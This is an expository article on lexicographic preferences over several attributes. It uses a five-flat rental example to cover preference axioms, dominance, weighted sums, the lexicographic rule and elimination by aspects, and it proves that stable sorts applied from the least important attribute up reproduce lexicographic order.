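# Lexicographic preference over several attributes, and how sorting by one attribute at a time reproduces it

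## Alternatives, attributes and preference orders

A lexicographic preference is a way of ranking things that differ in several attributes. Someone with such a preference compares two things on the most important attribute first, and considers each less important attribute only if the two tie on all the ones before it. The name comes from dictionaries, which place *azure* before *baby* because *a* comes before *b*, regardless of the letters that follow.

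In a lexicographic preference, the first criterion that orders a pair of alternatives determines the preference for that pair (Mandler 2020, *The lexicographic method in preference theory*). Economists know this rule mainly as an awkward case because, over continuous quantities, it produces an orderly preference that no utility function (one number per alternative, higher for better) can represent. Psychologists study it as a possible shortcut in everyday choice. Anyone who has sorted a spreadsheet by one column and then by another may have produced a lexicographic ranking without knowing it.

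### Five flats

The things a person ranks are *alternatives*, and the respects in which they differ are *attributes*. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Ralph Keeney, 1975) defines an attribute as a scale that measures how far an alternative achieves some objective. *A Survey of Multiattribute/Multicriterion Evaluation Theories* (Peter Fishburn, 1977) uses the term more broadly, allowing an attribute's levels to be numbers, colours or verbal descriptions. It assumes n attributes, gives each attribute i a set Xᵢ of possible levels, and represents an alternative x by its list of levels (x₁, …, xₙ). The numbering of the attributes does not indicate their importance.

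Suppose a tenant is choosing among five flats and cares about bedrooms, the commute and the rent.

| Flat | Bedrooms | Commute (minutes) | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 30 | 900 |
| B | 3 | 40 | 1200 |
| C | 2 | 20 | 1000 |
| D | 3 | 40 | 1100 |
| E | 2 | 30 | 800 |

Flat A is thus the list (2, 30, 900). The list describes the flat, but deciding which levels are better is a separate judgement. This tenant prefers more bedrooms, a shorter commute and a lower rent.

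Describing a flat by three numbers assumes that any two flats with the same numbers are equally good, even if one overlooks a park and the other a nightclub. Fishburn warns against taking this assumption lightly, since breaking a thing into attributes can lose something about it. If the view matters, it can be added as a fourth attribute.

The two bedroom levels, three commutes and five rents in the table give 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 possible lists, but only five are available on the market. Many axiomatic theories of preference assume that the person can compare all 30, including unavailable ones such as a three-bedroom flat twenty minutes away for 800.

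### Preference and indifference

The notation x ≻ y means that the person strictly prefers x to y, and x ∼ y means that she is indifferent between them, that is, she finds them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives four properties that writers usually take to be part of the meaning of strict preference and indifference. Nobody strictly prefers x to y and also y to x. If x ∼ y, then y ∼ x. Everything is as good as itself. And if someone strictly prefers one thing to another, she is not indifferent between them.

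It is often easier to start with weak preference, x ≽ y, which means "x is at least as good as y", and use it to define strict preference (≻) and indifference (∼). Then x ≻ y means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, while x ∼ y means that both hold.

A preference is *complete* if, for any two alternatives x and y, at least one of x ≽ y and y ≽ x holds. A tenant with complete preferences either prefers one of B and C or is indifferent between them. People cannot always compare alternatives in this way. The Stanford entry gives the example of someone who has no answer when asked whether it would be worse to lose the Giza pyramids or the giant panda as a species. A small change to one alternative can distinguish this from indifference. If the tenant finds B and C equally good, taking 10 off B's rent should make her prefer B, but if she cannot compare them, she may still be unable to after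 the discount.

Someone who wants only one flat doesn't need complete preferences. Once she knows that she prefers D to each of the other four, she doesn't have to decide how those four compare. To rank all five she does need completeness, because a full ranking determines how every pair compares.

### Transitivity

A preference is *transitive* if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. A tenant with transitive preferences who finds E at least as good as C, and C at least as good as B, also finds E at least as good as B. If ≽ is transitive, then strict preference and indifference are each transitive too. Transitivity is the most disputed of the standard conditions.

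A well-known counterexample to the assumption that indifference is transitive uses a line of 1000 cups of coffee. The first cup has no sugar, and each cup after it has one more grain than the cup before, up to 999 grains in the last. A drinker who likes her coffee unsweetened cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she prefers the first cup to the last.

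Strict preference can also fail to be transitive. In an example due to Schumm, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The only difference she sees between boxes 1 and 2 is in the red balls, and she prefers the one in box 1. Between boxes 2 and 3 she sees a difference only in the green balls and prefers the one in box 2. Between boxes 3 and 1 she sees a difference only in the blue balls and prefers the one in box 3. She therefore prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1.

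In the ornaments case, her preferences are already intransitive within each attribute. She prefers red ball 1 to red ball 2, but finds red 2 as good as red 3 and red 3 as good as red 1. This is the same problem as in the coffee example, and it also occurs with the green and blue balls. If her ranking of the balls of each colour were transitive, this particular cycle could not form.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she considers an improvement. A dealer can trade her through all three stamps until she has her original back and is 30 cents poorer, then start again. The argument assumes that the collector will always pay something for a better stamp. A collector who put money first and used stamps only to break ties would never pay, so the dealer could not exploit her this way,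 even though her preferences among stamps are circular. Many economists still treat transitivity as a requirement of rationality. Mandler follows a common convention in calling any complete and transitive relation "rational", a technical label that doesn't imply the preference is sensible.

### Weak orders and linear orders

A complete and transitive ranking is a *weak order*. It may contain ties, and because indifference is transitive the ties fall into clean groups, which then stand in line one behind another. A *linear order* is a weak order in which no two different alternatives tie. The five flats give examples of both, if the tenant looks at one attribute at a time (braces enclose flats that tie):

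- By bedrooms: {B, D} ≻ {A, C, E}
- By commute: C ≻ {A, E} ≻ {B, D}
- By rent: E ≻ A ≻ C ≻ D ≻ B

The first two are weak orders with ties. The third is a linear order, since no two flats cost the same.

Fishburn's condition for a weak order uses only strict preference and is convenient to test. It requires that x ≻ y and y ≻ x never both hold, and that whenever x ≻ z, any third alternative y satisfies x ≻ y or y ≻ z (or both). In the ranking by commute, C is ahead of B, and every other flat is behind C or ahead of B, as the condition requires. The coffee drinker's preferences violate the condition. She prefers the cup with no sugar to the first cup whose sugar she can taste, but a cup with one grain less than that is neither noticeably worse than the unsweetened cup nor noticeably better than the one whose sugar she can taste.

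### What dominance settles

Ranking the flats on each of the three attributes does not yet give an overall ranking, but it is enough to compare some pairs. One alternative *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every attribute and strictly better on at least one. D dominates B because it has the same number of bedrooms and the same commute, and costs 100 less. E dominates A in the same way.

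Dominance does not rank the other eight of the ten pairs. B has one more bedroom than C, but C is twenty minutes closer and 200 cheaper, and dominance cannot determine which of these differences matters more. The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009) attributes this weakness to the fact that dominance makes no assumption about the relative importance of the criteria. According to the manual, dominance is also rare in practice.

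An open pair is not a tie. E dominates A, and B is open against both. If open pairs were ties, B would be as good as E and as good as A, yet E is better than A, so Fishburn's test fails. Dominance is transitive, but it is incomplete because it leaves open pairs unranked.

Dominance helps a little in picking a single flat. A and B cannot be the best choice because other flats dominate them, which leaves C, D and E. Each of these is best on some attribute: C has the shortest commute, E has the lowest rent, and D ties with B for the most bedrooms. Keeney notes that once the dominated options are gone, choosing an option that does better on one objective means doing worse on another. Dominance helps less with a full ranking, because a dominated flat need only rank below the flat that dominates it, so A could still come second, behind E.

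Whether one option dominates another also depends on which attributes the table includes. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) works through a fictional choice among six options for a crisis response centre, two of which are dominated. It advises against eliminating those two, because the table leaves out cost. In the flats example, C would dominate E if rent were left out, since it has as many bedrooms and a shorter commute. With rent included, C does not dominate E, because E costs 200 a month less.

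### The weighted sum

Settling the open pairs requires some view of how the attributes relate to one another. The manual suggests first asking whether *trade-offs* are acceptable, that is, whether enough of one attribute can make up for less of another. It says that most public decisions allow them, with possible exceptions where ethical issues are central.

Where trade-offs are acceptable, the familiar tool is the weighted sum. Give each level of attribute i a score vᵢ, usually from 0 for the worst level to 100 for the best, and give each attribute a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The value of an alternative is then

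V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ),

and the higher total wins. Since the totals are ordinary numbers, the result is always a weak order.

We can compare B with C using weights of 0.4 for bedrooms, 0.3 for the commute and 0.3 for rent. Scores for each attribute rise linearly from 0 at the worst level in the table to 100 at the best. B scores 100 for bedrooms and 0 for both the commute and rent. C scores 0 for bedrooms, 100 for the commute and 50 for rent, because its rent is halfway between 800 and 1200.

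- V(B) = 0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 40
- V(C) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 45

C beats B because it loses 40 points for the missing bedroom but gains 30 for the commute and 15 for the rent. The same arithmetic gives D 47.5, E 45 and A 37.5, so the full ranking is D ≻ {C, E} ≻ B ≻ A. The tie between C and E shows that the weights make ten minutes of commuting worth exactly 200 a month. They make a third bedroom worth about 533 a month.

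Those rates come from the weights, and changing the weights can change the ranking. If the commute and the rent keep equal weights, B overtakes C once the weight on bedrooms passes 3/7, or about 0.43. A weight is also not the same as importance in the everyday sense. The Government Analysis Function warns against asking people how important a criterion sounds, because they may give safety, for instance, a huge weight even when the options hardly differ on it. Its guide recommends asking how much the swing from the worst level to the best would matter, so that the weight depends on the range of levels as well as on the attribute.

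The formula also requires that the rate of exchange between any two attributes not depend on the level of a third. If ten minutes are worth 200 a month in a two-bedroom flat, they must be worth 200 in a three-bedroom flat. This condition can fail. In the manual's example, the pleasure of eating a trifle depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, so adding up separate scores for the amounts may well get the ranking wrong.

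For a lexicographic preference, the tenant needs to know only which level of each attribute is better and in what order the attributes matter. She does not need scores, weights or rates of exchange. If bedrooms matter most to her, she prefers B, which has three, to C, which has two, regardless of their commutes and however low C's rent is.

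## The lexicographic rule

A lexicographic preference needs a *priority order*, which is a ranking of the attributes from most to least important. Number the attributes in that order, so that attribute 1 comes first. The rule is then:

x ≻ y if and only if there is an attribute k on which x has a better level than y, and x and y have the same level on every attribute before k.

With three attributes, x is preferred to y exactly when x is better on attribute 1, or the two are equal on attribute 1 and x is better on attribute 2, or they are equal on attributes 1 and 2 and x is better on attribute 3. If they are equal on every attribute, x ∼ y. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2021) gives this definition for attributes where a higher number is always better.

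Each attribute in the priority order is more important than all the later ones combined, which is a stronger condition than importance in the everyday sense. In the four-attribute example in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (2011), the first attribute is more important than the other three combined, the second is more important than the last two combined, and the third is more important than the fourth.

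### Ranking the five flats

Suppose the tenant's priority order is bedrooms, then commute, then rent. The five flats form ten pairs, and one attribute settles each pair.

| Pairs | First attribute on which they differ | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| B or D against A, C or E (six pairs) | Bedrooms, 3 against 2 | B or D |
| C against A or E (two pairs) | Commute, 20 against 30 | C |
| D against B | Rent, 1100 against 1200 | D |
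| E against A | Rent, 800 against 900 | E |

D wins all four of its comparisons, B wins three, C two, E one and A none, so the ranking is D ≻ B ≻ C ≻ E ≻ A. The weighted sum put B fourth, behind C and E, but here it comes second.

### From attributes to criteria

Mandler states the rule more generally, for a sequence of *criteria*. A criterion is any weak order on the alternatives. It can be the ranking by a single attribute or a yes/no test such as "the commute is at most half an hour", which sorts the flats into two groups. Write x ≻ᵢ y if criterion i ranks x above y, x ∼ᵢ y if it ties them, and x ≽ᵢ y if either holds. Then x ≽ y if every criterion ties x and y, or if the first criterion that does not tie them ranks x higher.

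The sequence may even be infinite, as long as every non-empty set of criteria in it has a first member. Otherwise, there might be no first criterion that does not tie x and y. This would happen if the criteria ran …, 3, 2, 1, with no beginning, and every one of them separated x from y. Every finite list meets this condition, so the problem does not arise for the flats.

### Why the result is a weak order

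Mandler proves that applying weak orders in sequence always produces a weak order. The proof has two parts.

The lexicographic rule is complete, meaning that x ≽ y or y ≽ x for any alternatives x and y. If x and y tie on every criterion, both relations hold. Otherwise, the preferred alternative is the one ranked higher on the first criterion that separates them.

For transitivity, suppose that x ≽ y and y ≽ z. The aim is to show that x ≽ z.

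1. Suppose first that every criterion ties x with y and also ties y with z. Each criterion's indifference is transitive, so every criterion ties x with z, and therefore x ∼ z.
2. Otherwise, let k be the first criterion that separates x from y, or y from z, or both. Every earlier criterion i has x ∼ᵢ y and y ∼ᵢ z, so x ∼ᵢ z, again because indifference is transitive.
3. Criterion k cannot rank y above x. If it did, it would be the first criterion to separate them, and y would be preferred to x, contrary to the assumption that x ≽ y. So x ≽ₖ y. In the same way, y ≽ₖ z.
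4. At least one of these two is strict, by the choice of k. Since criterion k is a weak order, x ≻ₖ z. (Transitivity gives x ≽ₖ z. If z ≽ₖ x held as well, all three would tie on criterion k, and k would separate neither pair.)
5. So k is the first criterion to separate x from z, and it ranks x higher. Therefore x ≻ z.

Steps 1 and 2 depend on each criterion's indifference being transitive. Suppose the tenant makes dominance her first criterion, wrongly treats the pairs it leaves open as ties, and settles those by the view. Flat A overlooks a park, B a street and E a nightclub. She prefers E to A because E dominates it. Dominance leaves B open against both A and E, so she goes by the view and prefers A to B and B to E. Her preferences form a cycle, E ≻ A ≻ B ≻ E. Step 2 fails because the first criterion "ties" B with both A and E but does not tie A with E.

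With a cycle like this, the flat she chooses depends on the order in which she compares the flats. If she compares E with A and then the winner with B, she takes B. If she starts with A and B, she takes E.

Houy and Tadenuma's *Lexicographic Compositions of Multiple Criteria for Decision Making* (2007) describes the same problem in welfare economics. The Pareto criterion ranks one distribution of goods above another if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, so it leaves many pairs unranked. A distribution is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's share. Ranking distributions by the Pareto criterion first and freedom from envy second can produce cycles, but the reverse order cannot, because freedom from envy is a weak order that sorts all distributions into two groups. In general, if the first criterion is a weak order and the second has a transitive strict preference,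 the combined strict preference is transitive. The tenant could therefore use the view first and dominance second without creating cycles.

### Ranking and filtering

Someone who wants only one flat can use the criteria as filters. She keeps the flats that do best on the first criterion, then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on. Filtering by bedrooms leaves B and D, which tie on commute. Filtering by rent then leaves D, which is also first in the full ranking.

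Houy and Tadenuma show that filtering and ranking always choose the same alternatives if the combined strict preference is transitive, so they agree whenever the criteria are weak orders. With less complete criteria, they can choose differently. Suppose the first criterion ranks x above z, the second ranks z above y, and neither compares any other pair. In the combined preference, x beats z and z beats y, so only x is unbeaten. Filtering removes z in the first round, which leaves nothing to beat y, so both x and y survive.

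### Dominance and the choice of priority order

A lexicographic preference always agrees with dominance. If x dominates y, then x is at least as good on every attribute, so x is better on the first attribute where they differ. This holds for any priority order, so the tenant will always rank D above B and E above A. Unlike dominance, the rule also ranks the other eight pairs, and those rankings depend heavily on the priority order.

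There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 priority orders for n attributes, so the flats' three attributes can be ordered in six ways.

| Priority order | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Bedrooms, commute, rent | D ≻ B ≻ C ≻ E ≻ A |
| Bedrooms, rent, commute | D ≻ B ≻ E ≻ A ≻ C |
| Commute first, the others in either order | C ≻ E ≻ A ≻ D ≻ B |
| Rent first, the others in either order | E ≻ A ≻ C ≻ D ≻ B |

Putting rent first moves D from first place to fourth. It also makes the other two attributes irrelevant, because no two flats have the same rent. Any attribute that takes a different value for every alternative has this effect when it comes first, so later attributes rarely affect the ranking when the first is finely measured, as price is.

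The six orders produce only four different rankings. Houy and Tadenuma prove that the order of the criteria can affect the choice if two criteria rank some pair in opposite ways, as bedrooms and commute do with B and C. Criteria that never conflict are easy to construct but of limited use. For example, the yes/no tests "rent at most 800", "rent at most 900", "rent at most 1000" and "rent at most 1100" give the ranking by rent in whatever order the tenant applies them.

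### Grouping the criteria

Consecutive criteria can be grouped without changing the final ranking, as long as their order is kept. By Mandler's theorem, any block of consecutive criteria combines into a single weak order, which can then serve as one criterion in a shorter sequence.

The tenant could start by combining bedrooms and commute. This gives {B, D} ≻ C ≻ {A, E}, and using rent to break the ties gives D ≻ B ≻ C ≻ E ≻ A. Or she could start by combining commute and rent, which gives C ≻ E ≻ A ≻ D ≻ B, and use that ranking to break the ties left by bedrooms. D then comes before B, and C before E before A, so the final ranking is the same. Both groupings rank any two flats by the first attribute in the original list that separates them. Sorting a list column by column uses the second grouping, which deals with the least important attributes first.

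### When different alternatives tie

Two alternatives tie only if they tie on every criterion. If the tenant is never indifferent between two different levels of the same attribute, flats with different lists cannot tie, so the ranking of the lists is a linear order. Two flats with the same list still tie.

Different lists can tie when a criterion treats several levels as equally good. Suppose the tenant considers all commutes from 30 to 40 minutes equally good. A two-bedroom flat at 900 with a 35-minute commute then ties with A, whose commute is 30 minutes. Fixed bands still give a weak order, unlike a rule that ignores any difference smaller than some tolerance.

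Yes/no criteria are the coarsest possible, but a few of them can separate many alternatives. A sequence of k yes/no criteria allows 2ᵏ combinations of answers, so it sorts alternatives into at most 2ᵏ groups. Ranking five flats without ties therefore takes at least three criteria, and three are enough if they are built by a method of Mandler's. The method is to number the flats from 4 for D down to 0 for A and write the numbers in binary: 100, 011, 010, 001, 000. Each digit becomes a criterion that ranks flats with a 1 above flats with a 0. The first puts D on top, the second puts B and C above E and A, and the third puts B above C and E above A. A tenant would not naturally think of these criteria, but they reproduce her ranking exactly.

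### Caring about one attribute only

A tenant who puts bedrooms first is easy to confuse with one who cares only about bedrooms, because they agree on all six pairs in which the number of bedrooms differs. For example, both prefer B to C. They disagree about D and B, where the tenant who cares only about bedrooms is indifferent and the lexicographic tenant prefers D because it is 100 a month cheaper.

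Goswami and colleagues note that this ambiguity comes up in choice experiments and suggest using strong monotonicity to resolve it. A preference is strongly monotone if the person strictly prefers x to y whenever x dominates y. To test for it, an experimenter has to include pairs that are equal on the apparently decisive attribute. If every pair differs on that attribute, the answers cannot distinguish the two kinds of people.

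### Leximin

*Leximin* first compares the worst entries of two lists, whichever attributes they belong to, then the second-worst entries, and so on. Unlike the lexicographic rule, it requires scores on a common scale, because without one we can't call a commute "worse" than a rent.

Sorted from worst to best, B's scores in the weighted sum were 0, 0, 100 and C's were 0, 50, 100. The worst scores tie and C's second-worst score is higher, so leximin ranks C above B, but the lexicographic rule with bedrooms first ranks B above C.

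Leximin also ties flats that have the same scores on different attributes. E scores 0 on bedrooms, 50 on commute and 100 on rent, so it ties with C, although the two differ in both commute and rent. Goswami and colleagues discuss the reverse rule, *lexi-max*, which starts from the largest entries and also orders the comparisons by the size of the entries, not by attribute.

### Elimination by aspects

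The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed *elimination by aspects* in 1972 as a theory of how people choose. An aspect is a feature that an alternative either has or lacks, such as a colour or a price below some limit, and each aspect has a weight. At each stage the person considers only the aspects that some but not all of the remaining alternatives have. The person picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every alternative that lacks it. The process ends when one alternative is left.

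Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, work through an example from the economist Gérard Debreu. A shopper chooses among two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy suite. The aspects are "Beethoven", "Debussy", and one feature unique to each Beethoven recording, such as its orchestra. Let the weights be 4, 4, 1 and 1.

- With probability 4/10 the shopper picks "Debussy" first and takes that record.
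- With probability 4/10 she picks "Beethoven", which eliminates the Debussy. The two orchestras have equal weights, so each Beethoven recording then has an even chance.
- With probability 1/10 each, she picks one of the orchestras first and takes that recording.

Each Beethoven recording therefore has a 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 probability of being chosen, and the Debussy has 0.4. If the shop stocks only one of the Beethoven recordings, the remaining weights are 4 and 1 for Beethoven and 4 for Debussy. The shopper takes the Beethoven with probability 5/9 and the Debussy with probability 4/9. Adding the second Beethoven recording makes the first less likely to be chosen than the Debussy, although it was more likely before.

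A fixed lexicographic preference cannot behave like this, because it involves no chance and its ranking of two records depends only on those two. However, Kohli and Jedidi show that elimination by aspects gives the same choice probabilities as a lexicographic rule in which the order of the aspects is random. The shopper follows one order on each occasion, but the order may change from one occasion to the next. Aspects with larger weights tend to come earlier.

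### Conditional priorities

Sometimes the level of the most important attribute determines which attribute is second most important. In an example from *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021), a diner cares more about the soup than the drink when the main course is meat, but more about the drink when it is the other main course.

Suppose the tenant puts bedrooms first. Among two-bedroom flats she then compares commutes, but a third bedroom would strain her budget, so among three-bedroom flats she compares rents. A new flat F has three bedrooms, a 30-minute commute and a rent of 1300. She prefers D to F, because both have three bedrooms and D is cheaper. She also prefers C to E, because both have two bedrooms and C is closer. No fixed priority order gives both preferences. If commute comes before rent, F beats D, and if rent comes before commute, E beats C. The position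 of bedrooms in the order doesn't matter, because neither pair differs in bedrooms.

*The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) represents such rules as trees. The most important attribute is at the root, and each level of that attribute can lead to a different next attribute. To compare two alternatives, one follows the branch they share from the root to the first attribute on which they differ. The alternative with the higher-ranked level of that attribute is preferred. The ranking of an attribute's levels can also depend on the branch. For example, a traveller might prefer flying if she leaves now but driving if she waits until next month.

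The ordinary lexicographic rule is the special case in which the tree never branches. Fargier and colleagues call this a linear tree. Branching allows more priority schemes. With three attributes of two levels each, there are three choices for the first attribute, and for each of its two levels there are two ways to order the remaining attributes. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 schemes, six of which are fixed priority orders.

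## Sorting on one attribute at a time, least important first

The tenant can rank her five flats without comparing them in pairs. If she sorts the list by rent, then by commute, then by bedrooms, it ends up in lexicographic order, with bedrooms as the most important attribute, followed by commute and then rent. She has to sort from the least important attribute to the most important, and each sort has to keep tied flats in their existing order.

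### Stable sorts

A sort arranges a list by a *key*, a value belonging to each item, such as a flat's rent. A *stable sort* keeps items with equal keys in their input order. Under the pairwise condition in Stanford's lecture notes *Sorting Lower Bounds, Counting Sort, and Radix Sort* (2026), if x and y have the same key and x comes before y in the input, x also comes before y in the output.

Not every sort is stable. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sorting IV* (2008) classes merge sort and counting sort as stable, and selection sort and heapsort as unstable. The programming language Python guarantees that its built-in sort is stable, according to Dalke and Hettinger's *Sorting Techniques*.

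The procedure applies a stable sort to the list once per attribute, working up from the least important to the most important. Each sort puts the best level first. Starting from alphabetical order, the flats move as follows.

| Stage | List |
|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C, D, E |
| After sorting by rent | E, A, C, D, B |
| After sorting by commute | C, E, A, D, B |
| After sorting by bedrooms | D, B, C, E, A |

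In the sort by commute, A and E tie at 30 minutes and B and D tie at 40. E stays ahead of A, and D ahead of B, because the sort by rent had put them in that order. The sort by bedrooms then moves D and B to the front without swapping them, and C, E and A keep their order behind them. The result matches the ranking from the ten pairwise comparisons.

Some software requires users to list the keys in this order. The function lexsort in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, accepts several keys and gives the last one the highest priority. To list Heinrich Hertz, Galileo Galilei and Gustav Hertz by surname and then by first name, a programmer supplies the first names before the surnames. According to an archived wiki page from the related project SciPy, this is because the function sorts on the first key, then on the second, and so on, keeping the previous order among equal keys at each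 step.

### Why the method works

Criterion 1 is the most important and criterion n the least, so the passes run from n down to 1. The claim to prove is that after the pass on criterion k, the list is in lexicographic order on criteria k to n. This means that whenever x comes before y, x is at least as good as y under the lexicographic rule that uses only those criteria.

After the pass on criterion n, the claim holds because the list is in order on that criterion. Now suppose it holds after the pass on criterion k + 1, and sort the list on criterion k. Take any two items x and y in the new list, with x before y.

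- If x and y differ on criterion k, the sort has put the better one first, so x is better on k. The lexicographic rule considers k before the less important criteria, so it ranks x above y, wherever the two stood before this pass.
- If x and y tie on criterion k, then x was already ahead of y before this pass, because the sort is stable. By assumption, x is at least as good as y on criteria k + 1 to n. Since k does not separate them, x is at least as good as y on criteria k to n.

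Every pair is therefore in the right order, so the claim holds for k. By induction, it holds after the last pass, so the list is then in lexicographic order on all n criteria.

*Radix Sort Revealed* starts the induction one step earlier, before any sorting. With no criteria in use, all items tie, so every list is in order.

The lecture slides *Radix Sort* prove the result another way, by following a single pair of items through all the passes. The pass on the most important attribute where the two items differ puts them in the right order, however earlier passes arranged them. Later passes keep that order because the items tie on the remaining attributes. For example, the sort by rent puts E ahead of C, the sort by commute puts C ahead of E, and the sort by bedrooms leaves C ahead.

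This second proof also shows that much of the sorting has no effect on the result. Six of the ten pairs of flats differ in bedrooms, so the sorts by rent and commute do not affect the final order of those pairs.

### Nipkow's machine-checked proof

Nipkow's *Radix_Sort* proves the theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a proof mechanically. The proof applies to any sorting algorithm, provided that the sort used on each column is stable, puts the rows in order of the key, and returns the same rows it was given, each the same number of times.

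Each row of data has n entries, in columns numbered from 0 (most important) to n − 1 (least important). Nipkow calls a list "sorted from i" if its rows are in lexicographic order after the first i entries of each are removed. The proof relies mainly on two lemmas.

1. Suppose that column i is in order and that, for each value in that column, the rows with that value are sorted from i + 1 among themselves. Then the whole list is sorted from i. The proof only has to compare neighbouring rows.
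2. If a list is sorted from i + 1, a stable sort on column i makes it sorted from i. Nipkow uses stability here in the following form: for any value, the rows that have it in column i form the same sequence before and after the sort.

If each row has n entries, any list of rows is sorted from n, because no entries remain to compare. Applying the second lemma n times gives a list sorted from 0, which is full lexicographic order.

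In the theorem, all the entries come from one linearly ordered set, and smaller entries come first. To apply it to the flats, we replace each level with its rank on its attribute, where 1 is the best. D becomes (1, 3, 4), B (1, 3, 5), C (2, 1, 3), E (2, 2, 1) and A (2, 2, 2). If the tenant considers two levels equally good, she gives them the same rank.

### Each pass puts a new criterion in front

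The proof can also be put in terms of combining criteria. A list is itself a criterion, since it ranks each item above the ones that come after it. A stable sort on attribute c produces the lexicographic order in which c comes first and the previous order of the list comes second. If L is the starting order, the passes on the flats build up this sequence:

- after rent: rent, L
- after commute: commute, rent, L
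- after bedrooms: bedrooms, commute, rent, L

Each pass gives its attribute priority over those sorted before it, so the last attribute sorted has the highest priority. This is the grouping described earlier that combines the less important attributes first.

The starting order L always comes last in the sequence, so it settles any ties the attributes leave. Suppose a flat G has the same bedrooms, commute and rent as A. If G comes after A in the original list, it stays after A in the sorted one, although the tenant is indifferent between them. The sorted list therefore doesn't show which flats tie. To find them, she could run the same passes twice, once on the original list and once on its reverse. The pairs that come out in different orders are exactly the pairs that tie on every attribute.

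Sorting twice by the same attribute makes the earlier sort redundant. If the tenant has sorted by rent, commute and bedrooms, and then sorts by commute again, the priority order becomes commute, bedrooms, commute, rent, L. The second "commute" applies only to flats that already tie on commute, so it cannot separate them and can be deleted. This leaves commute, bedrooms, rent, L, which gives the list C, E, A, D, B. Sorting by an attribute again therefore moves it to the top of the priority order and leaves the others in their existing order.

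### Ways to get the wrong ranking

Sorting by the most important attribute first gives the wrong result. If the tenant sorts the original list by bedrooms, she gets B, D, A, C, E. Sorting that list by commute gives C, A, E, B, D, and sorting the result by rent gives E, A, C, D, B. The flats are now ordered by rent, then commute, then bedrooms. Since no two flats have the same rent, this is the same as ranking them by rent alone.

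An unstable sort can also spoil the result. Selection sort fills the places in the list one at a time, swapping the best remaining item with whatever occupies the next place. Suppose the tenant has correctly sorted by rent and commute, giving C, E, A, D, B, and uses selection sort for bedrooms. It swaps D, the first three-bedroom flat it reaches, with C:

D, E, A, C, B

Then it swaps B with E:

D, B, A, C, E

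The remaining three flats have two bedrooms each, so there are no more swaps. The list is now in order by bedrooms, but A is ahead of E, although E dominates it, and C is no longer first among the two-bedroom flats. This happened because the swaps moved C and E to the places that D and B had left, regardless of where the other two-bedroom flats were.

Reversing a finished list causes a different error. The tenant needs to sort bedrooms from high to low and rent from low to high. Suppose her software sorts only from low to high. A stable sort of C, E, A, D, B by bedrooms, fewest first, leaves the list unchanged. If she then reverses it to put three-bedroom flats first, she gets B, D, A, E, C. The groups are in the right order, but reversing the list has also reversed the order within each group. B is ahead of D, which costs 100 less, and C has gone from first to last among the two-bedroom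 flats.

Python's sort has a setting for descending order that keeps tied items in their original order. Dalke and Hettinger show that reversing the list both before and after an ascending sort has the same effect. For the flats, the first reversal gives B, D, A, E, C. Sorting by bedrooms, fewest first, gives A, E, C, B, D, and the second reversal gives the correct list, D, B, C, E, A.

### Working from the most important attribute down

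Starting with the most important attribute does work if each later sort stays within the groups formed by the earlier ones. The tenant divides the flats into {B, D} and {A, C, E} by bedrooms. B and D tie on commute, so she orders them by rent, which gives D, B. In the other group, C has the shortest commute, and E comes before A on rent. Joining the groups gives D, B, C, E, A.

The textbook chapter *Radix Sorting* illustrates the method with a post-office machine that sorts packages by a five-digit number. The machine distributes the packages into ten piles by the first digit, then sorts each pile separately by the next digit. Stability matters less here than when sorting from the least important attribute to the most important. All the items in a group tie on every attribute considered so far, so an unstable sort can change only the order of items that tie on every attribute.

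Sorting from the most important attribute down also lets one stop early, because once an item is alone in its group, its remaining attributes can't change its place. *Radix Sorting* gives an example of eleven nine-digit numbers, 99 digits in all, where 22 digits are enough to sort them. The saving for the flats depends on the priority order. With bedrooms first, the tenant has to look at 14 of the 15 entries in the table, since only C is alone in its group before she reaches rent. She would need only the five rents if rent came first.

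Partial sorting of this kind is old. research!rsc's *Alphabetical Order* (2008) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth on lists of religious cult members from about 300 BC, found on the Aegean islands. These lists group names by first letter only. Greek tax ledgers from AD 134–135 list taxpayers by the first two letters of their names. Each list is a weak order in which many names tie.

Top-down sorting can also handle conditional priorities. The tenant who compares three-bedroom flats by rent and two-bedroom flats by commute can sort each group by its own attribute. With the extra three-bedroom flat F at 1300, she gets D, B, F for the three-bedroom flats and C, E, A for the two-bedroom flats, using rent to separate E from A. A fixed sequence of passes over the whole list would apply the same priorities to both groups.

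### Finding only the best alternative

The tenant can choose a single flat without sorting. She can filter the flats by one attribute after another, as before, or go through the list once, comparing each flat lexicographically with the best so far. That pass takes n − 1 comparisons for n flats. Python's `min` and `max` functions also make a single pass, as Dalke and Hettinger note, and need almost no extra memory.

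Filtering extends to sets of alternatives that nobody could list. In *lexicographic optimisation*, one maximises the most important objective, then maximises the next among the alternatives that achieved the first maximum, and so on. If X is the set of alternatives and f₁, f₂, …, fₙ are the objectives in priority order, the steps are:

1. Find the largest value of f₁ on X, and call it z₁.
2. Find the largest value of f₂ among the alternatives with f₁ = z₁, and call it z₂.
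3. Continue in this way, requiring at each stage that all the earlier objectives keep their maximum values.

Each stage has only one objective, so any method for solving single-objective problems works. For example, a firm that ranks safety above profit would first find the highest achievable level of safety, then the most profitable way to achieve it.

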